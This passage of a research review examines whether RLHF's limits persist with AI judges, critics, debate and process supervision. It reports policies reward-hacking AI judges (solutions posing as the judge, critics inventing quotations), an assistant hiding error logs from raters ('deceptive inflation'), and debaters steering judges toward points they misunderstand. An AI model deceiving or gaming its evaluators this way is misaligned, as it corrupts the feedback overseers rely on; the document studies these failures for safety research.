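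Training uses only the differences between scores, so leniency would do no harm if it raised every score equally. But a judge that can only accept or reject gives the same score to every proposal it accepts. Given one sound and one unsound proposal, Llama's verdicts would distinguish them about 5% of the time. A second prompt, labelled "aggressive", raised the share of unsound proposals Llama rejected to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound proposals it accepted to 74.4%. With this prompt, Llama would rank such a pair correctly about 41% of the time, wrongly about 11% of the time, and tie them otherwise. The large effect of rewording the prompt supports the survey's point about who controls the prompts.

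*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on a harder question: which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only preferences in which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

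These steps were necessary because experts often disagreed. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Discussion and requiring strong confidence raised it to 68%, and it was 77% for the final set. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in about 55 of 92 pairs (60%), compared with the 46 expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models is not very reliable. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different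 research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly they answered it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Using expert agreement as the standard is also a problem, because a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them. That could matter for later models, but it probably doesn't explain scores near chance on pairs where experts were confident.

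An accuracy of 60% would be less of a problem if the errors were random. A majority of 13 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right 77% of the time, the same as the experts' estimated agreement. Asking one model 13 times is not equivalent, because it may make the same mistake each time. Bai and colleagues got only a small improvement from averaging five samples of a model's reasoning.

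### Aligning the judge

Even a very capable AI judge might have the wrong goals. A developer who wants to use one to produce an aligned policy must first find a way to align the judge, which Casper and colleagues call the bootstrapping problem. Similarly, Bai and colleagues say AI supervision may keep working as models improve if the supervisor's capabilities grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and if it "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

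The best reply is that the first judge can be simple enough for people to check. It helps train a better judge, which helps train the next one, and so on. Whether this works depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose that judge $k$ gets $e_k$ percent of labels wrong, that a share $\lambda$ of those errors carries over to its successor, and that each new judge adds $\delta$ percentage points of its own:

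$$e_{k+1}=\lambda e_k+\delta$$

If the error rate starts at 1% and $\delta=1$, then with $\lambda=0.8$ it rises but never exceeds 5%. With $\lambda=1.1$, each judge magnifies the error it inherits, and the rate passes 18% after ten successors. The bootstrapping argument shows that the chain needs a sound beginning and some way of correcting errors, but not which of these cases is realistic.

People can sometimes measure an AI judge's errors on tasks they could not judge themselves. For instance, a mathematician could take published proofs that experts have verified, remove a necessary step from half of them, and count how many of the altered proofs the judge rejects. A good result would be evidence that the judge can check proofs, although gaps planted by a person may be easier to find than those produced by a policy trained to win approval.

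AI judges may also have weaknesses that people lack, such as the vulnerability to certain adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) that Casper and colleagues mention. If a single model supplies all the labels, a phrase that fools it can affect the whole dataset, whereas a phrase that fools one of OpenAI's 40 contractors may not fool the others. Using several models as judges would help only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

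### What happens to the ten limitations

AI feedback removes none of the ten limitations except in name. The survey describes one of them as *people* failing to judge difficult tasks, which no longer applies as worded when an AI is the judge. But the policy is no better off if the AI fails on the same tasks, so the table treats a limitation as passed on if the AI judge has an equivalent one.

| Fundamental limitation | Effect of AI feedback | Reason |
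|---|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks poorly | Reduced or passed on, depending on the judge | An AI judge may notice what raters miss, but on safety proposals the best model did worse than experts |
| Evaluators can be misled | Passed on | The policy can exploit an AI judge's errors, which may differ from a person's |
| Better feedback data costs more | Reduced | AI labels are cheap, but checking the judge still takes skilled people |
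| Richer feedback is less efficient | Reduced | A model can supply probabilities or scores for little more than the cost of a comparison |
| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Passed on | The judge's preferences still become a single score |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Passed on | Someone must choose the principles and settle conflicts between them |
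| Reward models generalise badly from correct labels | Reduced slightly | More labels cover more cases, but never all of them |
| Imperfect rewards lead to reward hacking | Passed on | Overtraining against AI labels produced harsh answers and stock phrases |
| Policies fail in deployment | Reduced slightly | Models can write more varied training prompts, but deployment will still differ |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Passed on | Power is useful whoever supplies the labels |

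For difficult tasks, whether the limitation is fundamental depends on the definition of RLHF. Under the family definition, a single AI judge that reliably found the gap on page 31 would show that the limitation is not fundamental for proofs, even if other AI judges did badly. Under the narrow and overseer definitions, that judge would be outside RLHF, so the limitation would still count as fundamental.

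When people's values differ, AI feedback makes the choice of whose values to follow easier to see, but no easier to agree on. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, but 100,000 comparisons are too many for a person to read and work out whose values they favour. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders develop such principles in future.

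## AI critics and debate: whether an assisted judge is still the human rater

AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model, but a developer can also keep the rater and add AI help. Two of the limitations the survey calls fundamental are that people judge difficult tasks poorly and that a model can mislead them. If AI help overcomes these limitations, they apply only to people who judge alone. Otherwise, they may apply to any procedure in which a person makes the final judgment.

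### Three arrangements

The rater choosing between the two forty-page proofs from the first section could read an AI critic's report or hear two AI systems debate which proof is valid. An AI model could also take the rater's place as judge of the debate. Researchers usually choose a model weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person overseeing a more capable system.

| Arrangement | Narrow definition | Overseer definition | Family definition |
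|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads an AI critique | Outside, on a strict reading | Included | Included |
| A person hears a debate | Disputable | Included | Included |
| An AI judge hears a debate | Outside | Outside | Included |

A debate with a human judge is hard to place under the narrow definition. A person evaluates speeches written by the models in training, so a developer who fitted a reward model to the verdicts and used it to train the debaters with reinforcement learning would have all three components. But the developer wants a verdict on the proof, and the judge reaches it with the help of two AI systems.

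A talk about one debate research programme, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, says the aim is for the person to fully understand why the answer is correct, using the model only as a tool for getting there. This is stricter than the overseer definition requires.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that their raters missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the larger models in the 2022 study wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Whether critiques keep helping as models improve depends on which of these effects grows faster.

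Also in 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people questions that non-experts struggle with and let them chat with an unreliable AI model. People did better with the model than either did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. Even so, Casper and colleagues cite this work for its argument that human feedback alone will not be enough to oversee superhuman systems.

Confirming a bug is usually easier than finding one, so a critic should be especially useful for code. McAleese and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2024. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and recorded what they had changed. The team then used RLHF to train a critic to point out such flaws. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, although the team tested it on the same kind of inserted bugs it had trained on. Jan Leike described the results in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning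 from Human Feedback*.

The critic's effect on human judges was less clear, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The judges had to decide whether programs were correct without running them or writing tests. They were more accurate on average with the critic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Critics also report flaws that do not exist. Suppose half of a set of programs contain a bug, and a critic reports a bug in 80% of the faulty programs and 30% of the correct ones. A rater who believes every report will judge 75% of the programs correctly. A rater who can tell real bugs from imaginary ones 90% of the time will judge 84.5% correctly. Perfect checking would raise this only to 90%, because the rater still wouldn't know about the bugs the critic missed.

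Another OpenAI experiment in Leike's talk made the answers themselves easier to check. The team trained two models to convince a small verifier, one with correct solutions to school mathematics problems and the other with incorrect ones. Over successive rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging whether it was right. When the team trained a model only to get correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions, so a model can evidently become harder to oversee even without being rewarded for misleading people.

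### Why a debate might exceed its judge's ability

Debate is meant to let a judge settle a large question by checking one small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one call to a software library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version. A human judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

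The potential saving is enormous. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, and a rater judges any single step correctly 99% of the time. If the rater has to check them all, the chance of doing so without a mistake is

$$0.99^{1024}\approx 0.00003$$

or about one in 30,000. In a debate, an opponent who knows where the error is can say which half of the proof contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, because $2^{10}=1024$, and the rater judges it correctly 99% of the time.

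This argument assumes that the proof can be divided into steps a person can judge, that the honest debater can find the flaw, and that the rater's mistakes are random. In the original theory of debate, published in 2018, the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

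Debate could also make judges harder to mislead. In ordinary RLHF, nobody contradicts a chatbot that is confidently wrong, whereas in a debate the opponent gains by exposing the mistake.

### The 2024 experiments and hidden information

Researchers often measure the value of an opponent by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In the usual version, they assign it the wrong answer half the time.

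Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, quoting passages as evidence. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Consultancy had the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

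The judge was part of the problem with consultancy. According to another talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it is right whenever it disagrees. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a better-calibrated judge. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but stronger consultants did not.

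These are good results, but they concern missing information, which the 2023 survey classes as a tractable problem. They don't show that debate helps a judge who already has all the information.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that. They had weak AI judges assess stronger models on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, in many cases with no information hidden from the judges. Debate still did better than consultancy, but when nothing was hidden it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

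### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, followed an exchange with one or two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The groups were balanced so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

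After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. With a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Because fewer than half were right at first, tossing a coin for the second answer would, on average, have produced almost nine points of the 16-point gain. Coin tosses would also give 53 or more correct answers out of 92 fairly often.

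Another group heard a debate and then discussed it with one another. The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the discussion did not raise it further. The increase from the debate was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the two groups together reached about 61%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

An accuracy of 61% is low for training labels. Keeping only the verdicts in which judges reported at least 85% confidence raised it to 75%, but left 27.6% of the verdicts. At that rate, a developer would need about 3,600 verdicts to get 1,000 labels, and about 250 of those labels would still be wrong. A majority vote among several judges, weighted by confidence, was 65.3% accurate.

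AI judges responded differently to the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments with AI judges are therefore an unreliable guide to how people would respond to a debate.

### AI judges in 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information from the judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than standard consultancy because the proposer never had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

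They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
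| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Because the same two pairs lacked both a clearly better critic and a judge that reliably checked its claims, five pairs are too few to show which matters more.

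Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This helps training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for a mistake.

A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence for AI critics than for the theory of debate, in which the value comes from narrowing a dispute over several rounds.

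That experiment involved no training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind trained a model against a weaker AI judge on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Eventually, nearly all of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers became less accurate.

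Adding a critic that earned reward when the solver lost kept the judge reliable for much longer. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45$$

That accuracy stayed near its peak is the more valuable result, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. The DeepMind team also tried showing the judge two solutions to compare, as in ordinary RLHF, and the policy learned to exploit that judge even faster than a judge that saw only one.

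However, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by being verbose, so the team had to cap its length, testing limits of up to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction. In a concurrent experiment, Wells and colleagues also found that debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

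The critic's main difficulty may have been conveying its assessments to the judge. It learned to classify solutions accurately when the team used correct answers to train it as a judge, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the existing judge of the truth.

These 2026 results show that, with AI judges, a critic can help a weaker judge even when nothing is hidden, and can slow reward hacking during training. They give a reason to expect that a critic would also protect human judges, but they don't show that it would.

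### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose now that neither debater knows which of the 1,024 steps is wrong. The opponent can only guess which half contains the error, and has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row. For an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 512 steps, the task debate was supposed to avoid.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates they held on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

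The researchers illustrate the problem with a very large number whose prime factors nobody can find. A quick test shows the factors exist. A dishonest debater claims there are none below some value $X$ and none above it, so one of the two claims must be false. To know which one to attack, the honest debater would need to know where a factor lies. A judge would probably see through this trick, but the researchers could not find a general way to recognise such arguments. They conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong.

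Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The prover earns reward when it is right about the direction of the error. A person judges the last remaining claim.

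The estimator can respond to a flawed argument without finding the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will be off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little from hiding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover in this way, on average, without vastly more computing power.

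The price is that some honest arguments lose. A prover can rely on winning with a correct argument only if it can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\epsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means that the argument tolerates errors well. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives $\rho=4$, however many studies there are.

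A mathematical proof is much more fragile. If it has $q$ steps and fails when any one is wrong, the probability of failure can be as high as $q\epsilon$, so $\rho=q$. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates of $d$ rounds to provide a useful signal, compared with $q^d$ if the opponent picks subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, an argument with $\rho=4$ needs about 64 debates instead of 1,000, but a proof still needs about 1,000.

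The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with $q$, so each round can have only a few subclaims. That limits the saving, which is large only when $\rho$ is far smaller than $q$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A checker would then replace the human verdict on those subclaims.

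The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

The first attempt to train language models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou argue that the experiment's small scale does not fully explain the failure, but both models had only about a billion parameters, and more capable models might behave differently.

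### What the judge still has to get right

The mathematical theory of debate assumes that the final human judgment is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for a person who checks a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A developer would have to measure both rates for each use.

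Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. The rater in the earlier example misjudged 1% of steps at random, which did little harm because only one step needed checking. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that any given step depends on something the rater always gets wrong, such as a false belief about continuous functions. The chance that a valid proof of 1,024 steps contains at least one such step is

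$$1-0.99^{1024}\approx 99.997\%$$

A dishonest debater who knows the rater's misconceptions can steer the debate to a step the rater misunderstands and win. Narrowing the dispute helps the rater when the honest debater controls where it goes, but it can also leave the rater to decide a point they are likely to get wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, regards systematic human bias as a major problem. Debate is supposed to approximate the result of a much longer process of human judgment, and Irving warns that bias can make that process unsafe before anyone trains a debater. In safety research, for example, people like to believe that a new scheme will work. A jury would help only if its members had different misconceptions.

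People judge difficult tasks poorly partly because they work alone, and a critic that knows more than the judge can reduce this limitation by pointing to something the judge can check. But none of these experiments shows people reliably judging work that is too difficult for them even when they have all the information, so anyone who requires reliable labels cannot yet call the problem tractable under the overseer definition. The risk of being misled also remains whenever a fallible judge decides the reward, and a critic trained to win adds a second system with an incentive to mislead.

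## Process supervision and expert raters: changing what is judged and who judges it

AI critics and debate give the human judge an AI helper. Developers can also leave people to judge alone and instead ask them to judge each step of a solution, show them more of what the model did, or hire specialists. If the rest of the pipeline stays the same, each of these methods counts as RLHF under all three definitions. So if one of them overcame a limitation that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, the word "fundamental" would be wrong whichever definition we chose.

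### A right answer from a wrong step

A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a model's solution to this problem, slightly tidied here:

| Step | Label by outcome | Label by step |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
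| There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks | Correct | Incorrect |
| The answer is 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer. Since that answer, 12, is right, every step gets credit, including the claim that there are two days in a day. Process supervision scores each step. In this scheme, a step counts as correct only if it and every earlier step are correct, so the last step fails too. A process reward model is trained to predict these step labels.

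Uesato and colleagues also argue that judging steps could remove an incentive to manipulate people. A chatbot rewarded for users' overall satisfaction gains by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action by itself, an action that changes the user's preferences earns no extra reward for doing so. That would weaken one incentive to seek power, but only if raters ignore what the action led to. The mathematical experiments did not test this.

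### Human step labels in 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The team fitted a process reward model to these labels and used it for a simple kind of reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates and the reward model picked one. The team then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. The method has all three components of the narrow definition.

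The team compared it with training on final answers, either directly or through an outcome reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. In every case, a reward model helped choose the final solution from 96 samples.

| Starting point | Source of the reward | Bad reasoning behind a right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Answer key | 12.4% | 16.6% |
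| Prompted model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Model trained on human-written solutions | Answer key | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Model trained on human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Model trained on human-written solutions | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The last three rows show no measurable benefit from human step labels. Starting from human-written solutions made more difference, but those are demonstrations, not judgments of the model's outputs. The outcome reward model may have done well because it learned to check steps despite being trained on outcome labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

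The figures for bad reasoning on these grade-school arithmetic problems are also noisy. The 3.4% is an average over raters. It rises to 6.8% if one rater's objection is enough and falls to zero if both must object, so the two raters never objected to the same solution.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Raters had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a screening test. They also saw the correct final answer, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

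To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the reward model's probabilities that each step was correct. This favours short solutions. A solution with five steps rated 0.9 scores 0.59, while one with 50 steps rated 0.98 scores 0.36. Even so, the solutions the reward model picked from large samples were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

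Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their two large reward models were trained on different data, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of process supervision. Their best-controlled comparison therefore used smaller models trained on AI labels from the large process reward model, and process supervision again did better.

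| Experiment | Who labelled the steps? | Reinforcement learning? | Narrow definition | Overseer definition | Family definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, process reward model | People | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Lightman and colleagues, large models | People | No | Outside | Disputable | Disputable |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | An AI model | No | Outside | Outside | Disputable |

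It is disputable whether a method counts as RLHF when the reward model trains on the judgments but the model writing the solutions does not.

The 2023 study weakens one of the survey's claims. Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback unavoidable, because richer annotations take more effort. But without an answer key, a rater has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, and reporting its location takes little extra work. For a ten-step solution, a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. Reporting the position of the first mistake, or that there is none, allows 11 possible answers and carries up to $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. Explaining the mistake would still take more effort.

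Process supervision helps less when raters cannot judge the steps. The rater in the first section could not follow either forty-page proof past the opening pages, so asking for step labels would not uncover the gap on page 31. It might at least reveal that the rater cannot judge the proofs, because an honest rater would stop labelling after a few pages instead of choosing the more fluent proof.

### Labels from machines

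*PRM800K*, the dataset from the 2023 study, remains a standard source of human step labels, but few developers have wanted to pay for another like it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the cost of manual annotation makes the method difficult to scale.

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaced the annotators with sampling. A program has a model continue the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these labels still depend on the final answer. In the face-mask solution, the running total is already 12 after the claim about two days in a day, so nearly every continuation would reach the right answer and the bad step would get a high score.

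The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, a problem that *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct. If a step is correct but hard to build on, a weak model might finish the solution only 20% of the time. All eight of its attempts will then fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$, and the step will look wrong. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, this happens less than once in 1,000 cases. But a model that repairs earlier errors makes incorrect steps look correct.

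A language model can also judge the steps. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites evidence that this gives better training data than sampling. Such judging is AI feedback, so it falls outside the narrow and overseer definitions of RLHF.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model and set them aside. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labelling does not scale. Third, a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for reasoning tasks instead, but said its failure did not show that process reward models could not work.

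Later work has run into the same difficulties. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from the proof-checking language Lean, so each step must be translated from ordinary prose into Lean. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the translation cites the library's version of that fact in a form Lean rejects. Human-readable standards also differ. *LeanPRM*'s labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

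For *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for information before answering. The researchers' labels matched the model's 84% of the time on a sample of 50 runs. In a second audit, by a frontier model, agreement was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For intermediate reasoning, the judge had to decide whether a passage added anything useful.

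*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a process reward model is still a learned judge, which a policy can game. Better labels may not fully solve this reward hacking problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a process reward model trained without correctness labels resisted reward hacking better than a supervised one trained on the same dataset.

### Raters who see less than the model

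Raters cannot judge steps they don't see. The survey calls this problem, partial observability, tractable because developers can give raters all the information in the policy's observations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what can happen when raters don't get all of that information.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and a rater judges it from a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error in the log or suppress it. If the log does not mention the software, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6, and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will value the silent log at

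$$0.2\times(-6)+0.8\times 0=-1.2$$

Hiding the error makes the outcome look 3.8 points better when it is really one point worse. Honesty looks better only if the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%).

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy makes the rater overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, so it looks better. When raters are too suspicious, they cause a different fault, overjustification, in which the policy corrects their underestimates at the expense of the task. For example, if raters distrust a silent log after a successful installation, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compares the two faults to a child sweeping dirt under the couch and a child carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents notice.

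Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy looks worse, then the best-looking policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also covers DPO, so dropping the separate reward model would not help.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed might try to correct for it. The paper's other main theorem shows how far this can go. Let $G$ list the true value of every possible course of events. Let each row of the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ give the probabilities that a rater assigns to those courses of events after seeing one particular log. The rater's choices then depend only on $\mathbf{B}G$, the expected values. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of $\mathbf{B}$, the feedback is equally consistent with any

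$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G'=0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any set of values that some reward function could produce. The constant is harmless because it does not change which policy is best. If $G'$ can only be zero, the feedback determines everything that matters. Otherwise it leaves the true reward undetermined.

In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, and success is worth 4 with suppression and 6 without. A system can learn only the average, 5, from the rater's comparisons. Values of 100 with suppression and −90 without have the same average, and a system that inferred those values would learn to suppress errors whenever it could.

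The ambiguity is absent in the example with the long logs, where the feedback does determine the true values. The team also tested four simulated cases in which standard RLHF failed to find the best policy. RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

None of this contradicts the survey. If raters see everything, $\mathbf{B}G'=0$ only when $G'=0$, so the ambiguity disappears. The theorem covers cases where developers have not applied the survey's remedy, and it shows what is at stake when they can't. Lang and colleagues expect raters to miss more by default as models do more of their work in the background with software tools. Reading a log of 10,000 lines at two seconds a line would take over five hours. A developer could combine a few evaluations based on the full record with many based on part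 of it, but partial observability then becomes a problem of limited time and money. The remedy also gives raters only what the policy itself observes, which may not show that a repair will fail next winter.

### The price of an expert's time

A system administrator knows that an error can occur without appearing in the log, and a mathematician may be able to follow a proof beyond its opening pages. But specialists are expensive, and Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental.

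In the December 2022 exchange, Shlegeris thought that research on making RLHF learn from fewer labels was probably useful, but he did not normally recommend it. He preferred work on schemes such as recursive oversight. A commenter questioned the distinction, arguing that if RLHF needed fewer labels, developers could afford human experts with plenty of time to deliberate. The commenter expected this to work at least as well as several rounds of debate, or of similar schemes, judged by lay people in a hurry.

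Replacing lay raters with experts on the same budget would require RLHF to learn equally well from far fewer labels. Suppose a developer can pay lay raters for 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. Experts who charge five times as much an hour and spend four hours on each comparison could make only about 417 for the same money, a 240-fold reduction. Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling the most convincing wrong solutions made process supervision about 2.6 times as efficient, which would not offset even the fivefold higher wage.

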